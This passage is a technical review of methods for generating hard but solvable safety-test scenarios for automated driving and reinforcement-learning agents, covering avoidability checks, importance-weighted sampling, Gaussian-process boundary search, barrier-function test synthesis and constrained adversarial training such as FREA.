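The data came from 20 drivers who drove a fixed route for a total of 63 hours. The recordings contained 1,300 scenarios in which the car ahead braked, or 20.6 per hour. With ε at 0.1 per hour, the range had to contain 1 − 0.1/20.6, or 99.5 percent, of these scenarios. That put the limit on the lead car's average braking at 3.0 m/s². With ε at 0.01, the limit rose to 5.4 m/s².

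A second method, which fits a standard distribution for extreme values to the hardest-braking tenth of the data, gave limits of only 2.3 and 3.4 m/s². De Gelder and Op den Camp estimate that the method needs roughly 1/ε hours of data, so 63 hours are too few for the stricter setting. They also suggest a much lower ε for widely used systems, which would require far more driving data.

For preventability, they used the Intelligent Driver Model Plus, a car-following formula that never crashes if it reacts instantly. They gave it a random reaction time, with a mean of 0.92 s and a standard deviation of 0.28 s, and limited its braking to 6 m/s². The same scenario can now end in a crash on one run and a safe stop on the next, so a yes-or-no verdict from a single run would depend on luck. They instead estimate the probability of a collision,

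C(x) = runs of scenario x that end in a collision / all runs of scenario x,

and call the collision preventable if C(x) is below 0.5.

In the running example, the car needs 33 m to stop from 20 m/s if the driver brakes fully after reacting. It can travel the rest of the gap while the driver reacts.

| Gap | Longest reaction time that avoids a crash | C(x) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 0.58 s | 92% | not preventable |
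| 50 m | 0.83 s | 57% | not preventable |
| 60 m | 1.33 s | 8% | preventable |

At 50 m, 43 percent of the simulated drivers stop in time, and one success is enough to prove that the scenario is solvable. The threshold of 0.5 suits a regulator, who has to decide whether it is reasonable to expect a driver to prevent the crash. A tester who wants hard but solvable scenarios should keep every scenario in which at least one run succeeds, including the one at 45 m.

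The rule for the number of runs would also need to change. De Gelder and Op den Camp repeat a scenario until they are 99 percent sure whether C(x) is above or below 0.5, up to a maximum of 100 runs. Seven crashes in a row are enough, because the probability of that is only 0.8 percent if C(x) = 0.5. But in the 45 m case, the first seven runs all end in a crash more than half the time. The procedure would then stop before finding a driver who could solve the scenario.

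In their simulations, when the lead car slowed by 85 percent, decelerating at an average of 5 m/s², the driver could prevent a collision at 10 and 20 m/s but not at 30 m/s or more. At 10 m/s, the driver could prevent a collision with any vehicle that cut in more than 20 m ahead. When the driver approached a slower vehicle, C(x) stayed below 0.5 across the range they simulated.

They also calculated the driver's collision rate over all scenarios of each type, weighted by how often they occur. Out of 10,000 random runs, the driver crashed 9 times behind a braking car, 24 times after a cut-in and never when approaching a slower vehicle. A sampling method that concentrates on dangerous cases put the rate for approaching a slower vehicle at about 3 in a million.

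An automated system could beat these averages and still crash in scenarios that the human driver handles, if it does better in others. A standard that judges each scenario separately would not allow this. De Gelder and Op den Camp point out that this stricter standard could delay systems that would make traffic safer overall. They leave open which standard the public would accept. Only scenario-by-scenario results help find solvable test cases, because an average does not identify which cases the driver passed.

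All these results depend on the driver model. De Gelder and Op den Camp suggest tuning it to how people drive in simulators, because accident records rarely show whether a driver was attentive.

### Searching a recorded crash for a way out

A driver model tries one response per run, but after a simulated crash, a program can search a very large number of responses for one that would have avoided the crash. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* presents a scenario generator from NVIDIA and New York University that does this.

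The generator starts with random motorway traffic. After three seconds it turns the vehicle nearest to the tested car into an attacker, and half of the time it adds the second nearest. For three to five seconds, the attackers steer and accelerate towards the tested car within set limits. The researchers ran each of 70 traffic situations with nine attacker settings, and 208 of the 630 runs ended in a crash. The crash rate was about half when the attackers had the most freedom and 12 percent when they could barely accelerate. The program produced about 240 scenarios an hour, of which up to 80 were accidents.

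To check whether a crash was avoidable, the program holds the paths of all the other vehicles fixed and starts half a second before the crash. It divides the tested car's possible positions into cells 0.5 m apart, and its speeds and headings into steps. It marks every state that the car can reach in the next half second, then deletes those that are off the road or collide with another vehicle. It repeats this until just after the time of the crash. If any state remains, there was a safe path. If none does, the program starts again half a second earlier.

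By this check, an ideal system that acted about two seconds before impact could have avoided more than 90 percent of the accidents. The program also counts the safe paths, measures how narrow they are and calculates how much steering and acceleration they require. A tester can therefore rank the solvable crashes by difficulty without running a reference policy on them.

However, the ideal system knows in advance where every other vehicle will go. Their paths are also fixed, so the attacker doesn't follow when the car swerves. The result holds for a test that replays the recorded paths, but an attacker that could react might block the escape. The researchers built a version in which other vehicles could react, but it was too slow and used too much memory to be practical.

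The check in *Teach-to-Crash*, described earlier, tests only for free space around the car and does not search for a path. Ghazal and colleagues leave a proper reachability analysis to future work.

The researchers' generator uses one language model to write scenarios with two hostile cars and a stronger model to redirect the search when it stalls. When they replaced the simulator's autopilot with TransFuser, a learned driving system, the share of 60 mph collisions that passed the avoidability check rose from 40 to 84 percent. They also tested the autopilot on scenarios from two other generators. When they lowered the speed from 60 to 48 mph, the avoidable share rose from 24 to 79 percent for ChatScene, which also uses a language model, but stayed at 31 percent for PAFOT, which uses an evolutionary search.

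Lower speed makes the check easier to pass, because the check requires 57 m of clear road at 60 mph but only 37 m at 48 mph. Lower speed cannot help if the generator places a car right beside the tested one, which may be why PAFOT's share did not change. The label therefore depends on the generator and the tested driver as well as on the scenario. It also depends on the rule used to judge avoidability. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions*, which bases that judgment on what the sensors detected, excluded only 141 of 3,730 runs. Replaying each scenario from its start with several other policies would be a better check.

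### Using a group of trained agents

Researchers who train agents by reinforcement learning usually have several policies for the same task, because they try different settings and training is partly random. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, use such a group to select test cases. Their method, Multi-Policy Test Case Selection (MPTCS), runs every candidate case with m strong policies and gives it the score

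difficulty = (number of policies that fail) / m, if at least one policy passes, and 0 otherwise.

With 15 policies, a case gets the highest possible score, 0.93, if 14 of them fail it, and 0 if all 15 do. To keep the cases varied, the method sorts them into cells by how much the policies' experiences differ and how confident the policies are at the start, then keeps only the hardest case in each cell.

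Betten and colleagues tested the method on simplified versions of four Atari games. They trained more than 100 policies for each game, ranked the best by score, and assigned them alternately to a group that selects cases and a group of 20 that evaluates them. A test case was a game state together with the random numbers that determine everything the game does afterwards. A policy failed if the game ended within ten steps.

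The study first ran MDPFuzz, an existing test generator, against its best policy and collected at least 20,000 failures per game. The table compares two ways of choosing test cases, one based on a single policy's failures and the other on the scores of 15 policies.

| Game | One policy's failures known to be solvable | Failure rate of the 20 new policies, cases chosen by one policy | Failure rate, cases chosen by 15 policies |
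|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 74% | 42% | about 47% |
| Breakout | 63% | 24% | about 41% |
| Seaquest | 89% | 50% | 61% |
| Space Invaders | 38% | 88% | about 94% |

The last two columns show that difficulty carries over to policies that took no part in the selection. In Breakout, when one policy fails a case, the failure is mostly due to that policy's own weakness, since three quarters of the new policies pass. Selecting cases with a group of policies makes the most difference in this game. When Betten and colleagues also used the difficulty score to guide the search for new cases, the failure rate in Seaquest reached 92 percent, compared with 77 percent for cases chosen by one policy.

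The experiments used selection groups of 2 to 20 policies. Larger groups yielded harder cases, but each extra policy added less than the one before, while the computation required rose in proportion to the size of the group.

### Backtracking to the edge

MPTCS finds hard cases by trying many candidates. A search that backtracks from dead ends can instead lead directly to states at the edge of the unavoidable set. Tappler and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, call the members of that set *bad states*. A *boundary state* lies outside the set, but at least one action there can lead to a bad state.

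Their program plays the game one action at a time. When it fails, it goes back to the previous state and tries another action. If every action from a state leads to failure, it abandons that state and goes back further. Once it reaches the goal, every state on the path to the goal that has an abandoned state next to it becomes a boundary state. Suppose the program goes from state 1 to state 2, finds only dead ends there, returns to state 1 and reaches the goal through state 6. State 1 is then a boundary state because one action from it led to the goal and another led to certain failure.

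In a game with chance events, the program repeats each action to avoid missing rare outcomes. It needs 22 tries to have a 90 percent chance of seeing an outcome with a probability of 0.1.

Tappler and colleagues used the method on agents trained to play the video game Super Mario Bros. They started each agent ten times from each boundary state and let it play for 40 steps. The agent with the most available actions failed in about 38 percent of the tests, while the agent with the fewest, which could only run and jump to the right, failed in 10 percent. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas training had taken several days on a computing cluster.

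The starting states in this test are solvable, because the program reached the goal from each of them using only the two moves of the simplest agent, which the other agents could also make. The abandoned states may not all have been hopeless, since an agent that could run left might have escaped from some of them. That would make a boundary state easier than it seems, but the test would still be fair.

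Another of their test suites does not guarantee that its cases can be solved. It stops a few steps before a boundary state and forces the agent through every possible combination of actions before handing over control. Some combinations can leave the agent alive but unable to avoid failure, so failing in those cases is not evidence of poor skill. A third suite starts the agent slightly before or after each boundary state on the known solution, so its cases stay solvable. This suite found failures near two boundary states where the basic test had found none.

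### When every reference policy fails

If one driver or policy passes a scenario, that proves another system could pass it too, provided that the other system has the same abilities, starts in the same state and faces the same behaviour from everyone else. In the Atari games, the fixed random numbers ensured that every policy faced the same events.

Even if every policy fails a case, that does not show the case is unsolvable. In Space Invaders, 62 percent of the failures were cases that no policy passed. Betten and colleagues suspect that many of these are unsolvable, which is plausible given how strong the policies were. But MPTCS discards them all, including any solvable ones, which are harder for this group of policies than every case MPTCS keeps. If the group lacked the only policy that passes the hardest of the kept cases, that case's score would drop from 0.93 to 0.

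The results in Asterix suggest that, in practice, a solvable case can look impossible because the evaluation group lacks a policy that can pass it. When Betten and colleagues kept the 2,500 hardest cases without sorting them into cells, the new policies failed 95 percent of the time, and one policy accounted for 91 percent of the passes. Without that policy, nearly all of these cases would have looked impossible. All the policies learned by the same algorithm, so they may share weaknesses. A planner or a human player might solve more of these cases than another dozen similar policies would.

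Exhaustive search can show whether a short test is solvable, even when every policy has failed it. Breakout has three actions and no randomness, so a computer can try all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible action sequences in a ten-step test. Driving offers far more choices at each moment, so a failed search there proves only that the program found no escape at the resolution it used.

Relying on a single reference policy, such as a driver model, also biases comparisons. If the test includes only scenarios that the driver model passes, an automated system can match the model's perfect score but never exceed it, even if it would avoid many crashes that the model could not. To show that the system is better, the tester has to include scenarios that the driver model fails but another policy or search has solved.

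It therefore helps to keep undecided scenarios separate from unsolvable ones. For the regulation's driver at 20 m/s, a simulated pass shows that gaps above 55 m are solvable, and the physics of braking makes gaps below 26 m unsolvable if the car cannot steer. The gaps in between remain undecided if the driver model is the only reference. An automated system that reached the same full braking after 0.3 s would stop in 32 m, so one run with it would show that most of these gaps are solvable.

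## Drawing the samples, with a worked example

Once a tester has a boundary, drawing scenarios from outside the unavoidable set can take just a few lines of code. Suppose a car at 20 m/s meets a stopped vehicle at a distance d between 0 and 200 m, with no room to steer around it. This car can brake at 8 m/s², harder than in the earlier examples, so ideal braking stops it in 20²/(2·8) = 25 m. At any shorter distance, a crash is unavoidable. The policy under test travels 10 m during its 0.5 s reaction time and another 33.3 m while braking at 6 m/s², so it crashes at every distance below 43.3 m. A better policy would have avoided the crashes between 25 and 43.3 m.

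The *nominal distribution* describes how often each scenario should occur in use. In this example, its density is proportional to the distance d, so the probability of a distance below x is x²/40,000. About 1.6 percent of encounters are unsolvable, and another 3.1 percent are avoidable failures of this policy. The tester knows the 25 m limit from physics but doesn't know the policy's 43.3 m limit, so they have to estimate the avoidable failure rate from tests.

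### Draw, check and discard

The simplest procedure is *rejection sampling*:

1. Draw a scenario from the nominal distribution.
2. Compute the safety metric without running the tested policy. For the car, this means comparing d with 25 m.
3. If the metric shows that the scenario is unsolvable, discard it and return to step 1.
4. Otherwise, run the policy and record whether it passes.
5. Repeat until the planned number of tests is complete.
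6. Report the failures as a share of the tests, together with the share of draws discarded.

For the car, step 3 removes about 16 of every 1,000 draws. The policy fails 3.2 percent of the remaining tests, and all of these failures are avoidable. Multiplying that rate by 98.4 percent, the share of draws that step 3 keeps, gives an avoidable failure rate of 3.1 percent over all encounters.

Some tools for describing scenarios have this kind of filter built in. *Scenic* (2020) presents a programming language in which a program represents a probability distribution over scenes. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021) explains that the user can add "require" statements, which every sampled scene must satisfy. A tester could write the condition d > 25 as a "require" statement.

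About 97 percent of the runs still end in a safe stop, so a tester who wants a harder test also has to discard scenarios far from the boundary.

### Keeping only the boundary band

Suppose the tester keeps only distances between 25 and 50 m. The policy now fails 67 percent of its tests instead of 3.2 percent. This band holds 4.7 percent of the nominal probability, so the avoidable failure rate is 0.67 × 4.7 = 3.1 percent, the same as before. The share of draws that the tester keeps during rejection sampling provides an estimate of the 4.7 percent.

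The tester may prefer to spread the tests evenly over the band rather than follow the nominal distribution. The policy then fails 73 percent of them, because short distances come up more often than they would in use. An *importance weight* corrects for this. It is the nominal density of a scenario divided by the density with which the test drew it:

w(d) = (d/20,000) / (1/25) = d/800.

A failure at 30 m counts as 0.0375 and one at 40 m as 0.05. If three tests at 30, 40 and 48 m give two failures and a pass, the estimate is (0.0375 + 0.05 + 0)/3, or 2.9 percent. With more tests it settles at 3.1 percent.

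These corrections work only if the band contains all the avoidable failures. If the band stopped at 40 m, the policy would fail every test and the weighted estimate would be 2.4 percent. Passes near the far edge suggest that the band is wide enough but do not prove it. Suppose the car's sensors also overlook one stopped vehicle in a hundred, at any distance. The avoidable failure rate is then about 4.1 percent, but tests between 25 and 50 m still give about 3.1 percent. The tester can include such failures in the estimate by also running some tests on the rest of the complement and weighting each group's failure rate by the group's nominal probability.

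Rejection sampling also wastes more draws as the band gets smaller. On average, the tester needs 1/P draws to get one scenario from a region with nominal probability P, which is about 21 draws for the band from 25 to 50 m and 145 for a band from 25 to 30 m. If a scenario has three independent quantities and the wanted range covers 5 percent of each, the tester keeps only one draw in 8,000. Checking that many draws takes little time if the check is a formula, but if it is a one-second search for an escape, preparing one test takes more than two hours.

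For the car, a formula avoids the waste. If u is a random number between 0 and 1, then

d = √(625 + 1,875·u)

always lies between 25 and 50 m and follows the nominal distribution within that range. Such a shortcut requires a simple boundary and few dimensions.

### Random walks that stay inside the region

Statisticians face the same waste when they sample from a small part of a large space. *A general framework for estimation and inference from clusters of features* (2015) describes the usual alternative, hit-and-run, which starts from one acceptable point and keeps moving to others.

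Let the car's speed v vary as well as the distance. A scenario is solvable if d is at least v²/16. Let the band reach to twice that distance, so that at 20 m/s it still runs from 25 to 50 m. The walk proceeds as follows:

1. Start from any scenario in the band.
2. Choose a random direction, which may change the speed, the distance or both.
3. Find how far the line in that direction runs, both forwards and backwards, before it leaves the band.
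4. Move to a random point on that stretch of line and record the new scenario.
5. Return to step 2, and drop the early part of the walk, which still depends on the starting point.

For example, a step that starts at 20 m/s and 40 m and changes only the speed can end anywhere between 17.9 and 25.3 m/s. Below that range the scenario would be too easy for the band, and above it the scenario would be unsolvable.

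Step 3 is easy when flat surfaces bound the region. In the algorithm from *NLP Sampling* (2024), each linear constraint limits the step in one direction, and the tightest limit on each side marks an end of the line. *Higher-Order Hit-&-Run Samplers for Linearly Constrained Densities* (2026) gives a variant that proposes only forward moves and lets the user choose a distribution of step lengths, which the algorithm cuts off at the boundary.

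The car's band is curved, so a straight line between two scenarios in it can pass outside it. The points (10 m/s, 12.5 m) and (30 m/s, 112.5 m) both lie on its far edge, but the point halfway between them is (20 m/s, 62.5 m), which is too easy. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) handles this case by trial and error. The algorithm picks a point on a long stretch of the line. If the point is outside the region, the algorithm shortens the stretch to end there and picks again. The samples still become uniform over the region in the long run, but the walk takes more steps than in a convex region.

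A uniform sample doesn't follow the nominal distribution, so the tester still has to weight the results. Successive scenarios also resemble each other, so a thousand steps contain less information than a thousand independent draws. Rejection sampling is therefore the better choice as long as the tester can generate enough scenarios to make up for those it rejects.

### Testing where the outcome is least certain

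An adaptive search uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next one, which rejection sampling and random walks don't do. In the simplest version for the car, the tester knows that the policy fails at 25 m and passes at 50 m, so the next test is halfway, at 37.5 m. The policy fails there too, so its limit must be higher, and the next test is at 43.75 m. After six tests the tester knows that the limit lies between 42.97 and 43.36 m, which puts the avoidable failure rate between 3.05 and 3.14 percent.

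Halving the interval assumes that the policy always behaves the same way and that a longer distance is never worse. The second assumption can fail, as Chou and colleagues found when a controller with more room at the start sped up and crashed more often. A search that assumes a single boundary would miss a separate range of distances where the policy fails.

With several dimensions and no such assumptions, testers often use a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the result of each untested scenario and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) summarises two ways of using it. One is to compute a confidence interval for each scenario. If the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold, the scenario counts as classified, and testers next try one that is still unclassified. The other is to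 test wherever the uncertainty is greatest. In a standard Gaussian process, that uncertainty depends only on where the earlier tests were, not on their results, so this rule explores well but does not concentrate tests near the boundary.

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, combine exploration with a search for the boundary. Their Gaussian process learns only from passes and failures and predicts a probability of failure p̂ for every scenario. Each round adds three tests:

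- The first goes where the model is most uncertain, to look for failures nobody has seen yet.
- The second goes where p̂(1 − p̂), plus a small bonus for uncertainty, is largest. This product is 0.25 when p̂ is 0.5 but only 0.09 when p̂ is 0.9, so the test lands near the predicted boundary.
- The third comes at random from the scenarios where the model predicts failure, in proportion to their nominal probability.

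The first two rules also favour scenarios that are likely to occur in use, but this preference weakens as the search goes on, and the tests eventually cover the unlikely parts of the boundary too.

At the end, Moss and colleagues use the model's predictions instead of running more simulations. They lay a grid over the scenarios, add up the nominal probability of every grid point where the model predicts failure, and divide by the total for the grid. For the car, with one point per metre, the avoidable failures are at 26 to 43 m. The distances of those points add up to 621, and those of all 200 points add up to 20,100, which gives 3.1 percent.

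Moss and colleagues applied the method to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during a landing. The search varied the angle of approach from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles, and counted a missed runway as a failure. On a simpler test problem with a failure region of similar shape, plain random sampling gave no basis for an estimate, even with 252,500 runs. They report that their method is supplementing the US aviation regulator's certification of machine learning in an autonomous cargo aircraft.

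The search maps the limits of the tested system but doesn't check whether scenarios are solvable. A tester who wants only solvable cases has to restrict all three rules to scenarios outside the unavoidable set. The method also slows down in long campaigns, because the time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of tests.

A robot experiment shows how much adaptive testing could help. In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) found a policy that succeeded 86 percent of the time overall, but 95 percent of its failures fell in a quarter of the starting states. It failed about half the time in that quarter and less than 1 percent of the time elsewhere. Their method retries starting states where the policy failed, then fills the rest of each round with the states farthest from any already tried. They use it to collect training data rather than to test, and a human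 operator takes over when the robot goes wrong. The operator and robot together completed 98 percent of these episodes, so nearly all the hard starting states were solvable.

### What a wrong boundary does

All these procedures take the boundary of the unavoidable set as given. Suppose a cautious tester assumes a reaction time of 1 s and braking at 4 m/s². The car then needs 20 + 50 = 70 m, so the test leaves out every shorter distance. An optimistic tester who assumes instant braking at 10 m/s² puts the limit at 20 m. The results for the same policy are very different:

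| Distances tested | Share of nominal probability | Tests failed | Unavoidable share of the failures | Estimated avoidable failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–200 m (correct limit) | 98.4% | 3.2% | 0% | 3.1% |
| 25–50 m (correct limit) | 4.7% | 67% | 0% | 3.1% |
| 70–200 m (cautious limit) | 87.8% | 0% | – | 0% |
| 20–200 m (optimistic limit) | 99.0% | 3.7% | 15% | 3.7% |
| 20–50 m (optimistic limit) | 5.3% | 70% | 15% | 3.7% |

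With the cautious limit, the policy passes every test, and drawing more samples would not change that. Drawing samples only from a narrow band just above 70 m would give the same perfect score. With the optimistic limit, the avoidable failure rate comes out about a fifth too high, and even an ideal car would fail 11 percent of the tests between 20 and 50 m.

Testers can check for caution by running the policy on some of the scenarios they excluded. With the limit at 70 m, the policy would pass 62 percent of them, which would reveal the error. Testers can check for optimism by running the best available controller on the scenarios they kept.

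Lin and Bansal's correction for learned boundaries automates the second check by moving the boundary until sampled states outside it no longer lead to crashes. This usually takes three or four rounds. For the car, an ideal controller started from 100 random distances between 20 and 50 m would crash about eleven times, and the longest distance at which it crashed would typically be within half a metre of the true limit. If the 100 distances were drawn from the whole range above 20 m, there would be a 57 percent chance that none fell between 20 and 25 m, in which case the error would go unnoticed. The check, like the tests, therefore needs to sample mostly near the boundary.

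Programmers often choose the constants by hand. Ghazal and colleagues describe the numbers in their avoidability check as heuristic choices, not taken from any outside standard. For the stopped vehicle with no room to the side, their braking rate of 6.5 m/s² and margin of 1.5 m give a limit of 32.3 m. A tester who used this limit to select scenarios would leave out a third of this policy's avoidable failures.

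### Computing the hardest test with barrier functions

A tester can try to calculate the hardest scenario instead of sampling many hard ones. Akella, Ahmadi and colleagues (2023), in *Barrier-Based Test Synthesis for Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Timed Reach-Avoid Specifications*, do this without any knowledge of the policy under test. They consider robots that have to reach a goal by a deadline while avoiding obstacles.

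Their main tool is the *control barrier function*. This is a function h of the state x that is zero or positive wherever the system is safe, and for which every state offers some control u that satisfies

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition lets h fall quickly while it is large, more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all once it reaches zero. A system that starts in a safe state and always satisfies the condition therefore stays safe.

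For the car, a suitable function is the distance left over after ideal braking, h = d − v²/16. If the car brakes at a, ḣ = −v + v·a/8. This is zero at full braking of 8 m/s², so full braking satisfies the condition in every safe state. With α(h) = 2h, the condition at 20 m/s requires braking of at least 8 − 0.8·h. With 35 m to go, h is 10 and the car may coast. At 30 m it must brake at 4 m/s² or more, and at 25 m it must brake fully. At 20 m it would have to brake at 12 m/s², which it cannot do, so no safe control is left.

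Akella and colleagues use one barrier function for the obstacles and a second one, h_goal, which becomes positive when the robot reaches its goal. The tester chooses the position o of the obstacles. Let U(x, o) be the set of controls that satisfy the obstacle condition. The hardest test in state x is then

the o that gives min over o of ( max over u in U(x, o) of ḣ_goal(x, o, u) ).

The inner maximum is the fastest progress that any policy could safely make towards the goal. The outer minimum is reached at the obstacle position that makes this progress slowest. If the car's goal is to keep up its speed, its progress is its acceleration. The highest safe acceleration is 0 when the stopped vehicle is 35 m away, −4 m/s² at 30 m and −8 m/s² at 25 m.

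When an obstacle position leaves the robot no safe control, the method gives that position a score at least as low as any real progress would get. Unsolvable tests therefore count as the hardest, so the search finds them. Akella and colleagues ran the search from 1,000 random starting states in a simulation of a robot driving around a square area, and it reached that lowest score every time. In the examples they show, the obstacle is on top of the robot. On a 10-by-10 grid, the search places the obstacle on the goal.

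To avoid such tests, Akella and colleagues limit the obstacle positions the search may consider, and let those limits depend on the robot's state and the time. For the car, the limit would be d ≥ 25 m, and the search would choose exactly 25 m, the hardest test that a car can still pass. They prove that their search always finds a hardest test among the allowed positions. They call such a test "realizable", meaning that the tester can set it up, but the robot may still be unable to pass it. The test is solvable only if every allowed position leaves the robot a way out.

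The researchers tested the limited version on a four-legged robot walking to a goal across a 5 m by 5 m area while two other robots tried to block its way. The blockers could stand only on the corners of the one-metre grid cell the walking robot was in. The researchers calculated the best corners in advance and sent the blockers to new ones as the walking robot moved between cells. To stay safe, the walking robot had to keep at least 0.3 m from each blocker. At about 20 s, it cut a corner just as a blocker moved there, reacted slowly, and briefly came too close. It behaved similarly when they repeated the experiment.

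This exposes a weakness, but the corner rule does not guarantee that every situation was solvable. A blocker may move to a corner that the robot is already passing, and the calculation does not account for how fast the blockers can move. The calculation also covers only the robot's next action. Akella and colleagues acknowledge that it can therefore produce a sequence of tests that are each hard at the time but do not together form the hardest run.

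A single hardest test also has limited use for comparing policies. At 25 m, any car with a reaction time above zero crashes, so a good policy and a poor one get the same result. Tests spread between 25 and 50 m would distinguish the two and also give a failure rate.

### Sampling robot tasks in two stages

*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) looks for the boundary between success and failure by sampling scenarios first from the whole range and then near the boundary. In each scenario, a simulated robot arm must pick up an object and put it down within 3 cm of a target. A scenario has eight parameters, including the object's friction, mass and size, errors in the arm's joint positions, and the number of obstacles. A run fails if the arm misses or drops the object, hits something, or takes longer than 15 seconds.

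In the first stage, Kim ran a scripted controller 10,000 times on each of two arms, a Franka Panda with a two-fingered gripper and a UR5e with a suction gripper. The scenarios came from *Latin hypercube sampling*, which divides each parameter's range into as many slices as there are runs and draws one value from each slice. This covers each range more evenly than independent random draws. The Franka succeeded in 33.3 percent of the runs and the UR5e in 74.3 percent.

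The second stage used only the Franka. Kim divided the range of each continuous parameter into ten bins and found those in which the arm had succeeded 30 to 70 percent of the time. Kim then did another 10,000 runs, keeping each of these parameters within the range those bins covered and reserving 30 percent of the runs for heavy, slippery objects. The success rate rose to 63.9 percent. Both stages together took less than 14 hours on one workstation.

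The second stage was not very precise. It covered 31.1 percent of the zone where the success rate is 30 to 70 percent, while Kim expected about 40 percent from uniform sampling within the same narrowed ranges. This is probably because the method examines one parameter at a time. The same problem arises in the car example if both speed and distance vary. Middling speeds and middling distances may each give mixed results on average, but the lowest of those speeds combined with the longest of those distances can still be an easy case.

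Kim used the runs to fit a model that predicts the risk of failure. The model's AUC is the probability that it rates a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.754 with the first stage alone and 0.780 with both. Kim concludes that two stages work better than 20,000 uniform runs. However, the score given for those 20,000 runs is also 0.754, the same as for the first stage alone, and the list of experiments includes only 10,000 uniform runs for this arm. The improvement could therefore come from having twice as much data. The 0.760 score for sampling only near the boundary is an estimate.

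The runs also yielded a formula for the friction μ at which an object of mass m kilograms gives the Franka an even chance of success:

μ = (1.469 + 0.419·m) / (3.691 − 1.400·m).

An object of 0.1 kg needs a friction coefficient of 0.43. For 1 kg, the formula gives 0.82, but Kim's text gives 0.62, so anyone using the result as an operating limit should recalculate it.

This boundary marks where the controller under test starts to fail, not the edge of the unavoidable set. For the car, the same approach would concentrate tests around 43.3 m for the policy with the half-second delay, and around 70 m for one that reacts after 1 s and brakes at 4 m/s². Some of the Franka's failures with heavy, slippery objects may be beyond any controller, but the two-stage method doesn't separate these from the avoidable ones. A tester could separate them by running a second controller on the failed cases.

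Kim did have such a reference for a separate set of 68 fixed scenarios, all of which the scripted controller passed. Seven *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, failed all 68. One of them, a version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 with extra training, had scored 97.65 percent on a standard set of tasks in a different simulator. The scripted controller's success proves that the arm could do the tasks, but not that the models could, unless the images contained enough information to locate the objects.

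All seven models scored zero on the 68 scenarios, so their success rates could not be used to rank them. The models failed even the 20 scenarios with ordinary objects, normal lighting and central placement. Kim attributes the failures to differences in images, physics and objects between the simulators. Tests closer to the boundary of the unavoidable set would reveal nothing more about these models until they could pass the easy cases.

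## Training adversaries that must leave a way out

In the running example, the other vehicle stands still, so two numbers describe the scenario. If three other cars each update their acceleration and steering angle ten times a second for ten seconds, the description takes 600 numbers. The cars should also respond to the tested car. Few random choices of those numbers would make a hard test, so researchers train an *adversary*, a policy that controls one or a few nearby vehicles and learns by trial and reward to create difficult situations for the tested car.

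An adversary rewarded only for collisions tends to cause unavoidable ones, because they earn the reward even when the tested car makes no mistake. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, give the example of a sudden rear-end collision from a blind spot. They add that plausible driving does not prevent such collisions, because a manoeuvre can make sense for the adversary and still leave the tested car no escape.

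They state the remedy as a constraint. Let J(π, ω) be the reward that policy π collects in scenario ω. The adversary looks for the scenario with the lowest J for the tested policy, subject to

max over π of J(π, ω) ≥ δ,

so at least one policy must reach the safety level δ. In practice they check this with a single reference policy, a rule-based driver that knows in advance where the other vehicles will go. FREA, SaFeR and ScenePilot instead estimate whether an escape exists at every step of the drive.

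Mei and colleagues also argue that unsolvable cases harm training. The car receives the same penalty whatever it does, so it cannot learn which action is better and may become overly cautious. The evidence for this is mixed. In *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, Kim and Choi (2026) place a new vehicle in contact with the tested car and reconstruct the new vehicle's path backwards in time. A crash is then certain if the tested car keeps to its recorded path, and they do not check whether the car could avoid the crash by leaving that path. Yet a policy trained on their cases crashed in 22 to 24 percent of hard recorded scenarios, compared with 32 percent after training on unmodified recordings.

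Training on cases from Adv-BMT, an earlier generator that also works backwards from a crash, raised the rate to 38 percent. A guaranteed collision on the recorded path therefore cannot explain the harm by itself. Adv-BMT's vehicles left the road in 62 percent of cases and Kim and Choi's in 10 percent, so implausible driving may also contribute.

### FREA: learning where an escape exists

Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, let the adversary be aggressive only up to the edge of the unavoidable set. Their *largest feasible region* contains every state from which some policy could keep the tested car safe. They estimate this region once from recorded driving and then use it to train the adversary.

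They set h(s) to −1 while the nearest vehicle is more than 0.1 m away, and to 18 otherwise. The value function V* is the W* of the first section, the largest h along the trajectory under the best possible policy. V* is therefore −1 if some policy always stays more than 0.1 m from the other vehicles, and 18 if none does. The region consists of the states with V* ≤ 0.

Running the tested car in the simulator would reveal only the states in the region that this one car can handle. Chen and colleagues therefore recorded 300,000 samples from two driving programs, Expert and the Behavior agent that comes with CARLA. One third came from Expert in ordinary traffic, one third from the Behavior agent in ordinary traffic, and one third from Expert driving against an unconstrained adversary.

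The learning method comes from *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024). It trains two networks together. Q(s, a) estimates the worst value of h if the car takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Training moves it towards

(1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·max{ h(s), V(s′) },

where s′ is the next recorded state and the discount γ is 0.98. V(s) should equal the lowest Q of any available action. Computing that minimum directly would include actions that no recorded driver took, and the network could badly underestimate their danger. Zheng and colleagues instead fit V to the recorded actions with an asymmetric loss:

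L = |τ − 1(u > 0)|·u², with u = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The term 1(u > 0) equals 1 when u is positive and 0 otherwise. FREA uses τ = 0.9, so actions safer than the current estimate get a weight of 0.9 and more dangerous ones get 0.1. This pulls V towards the value of the safest recorded action, which it approaches as τ approaches 1.

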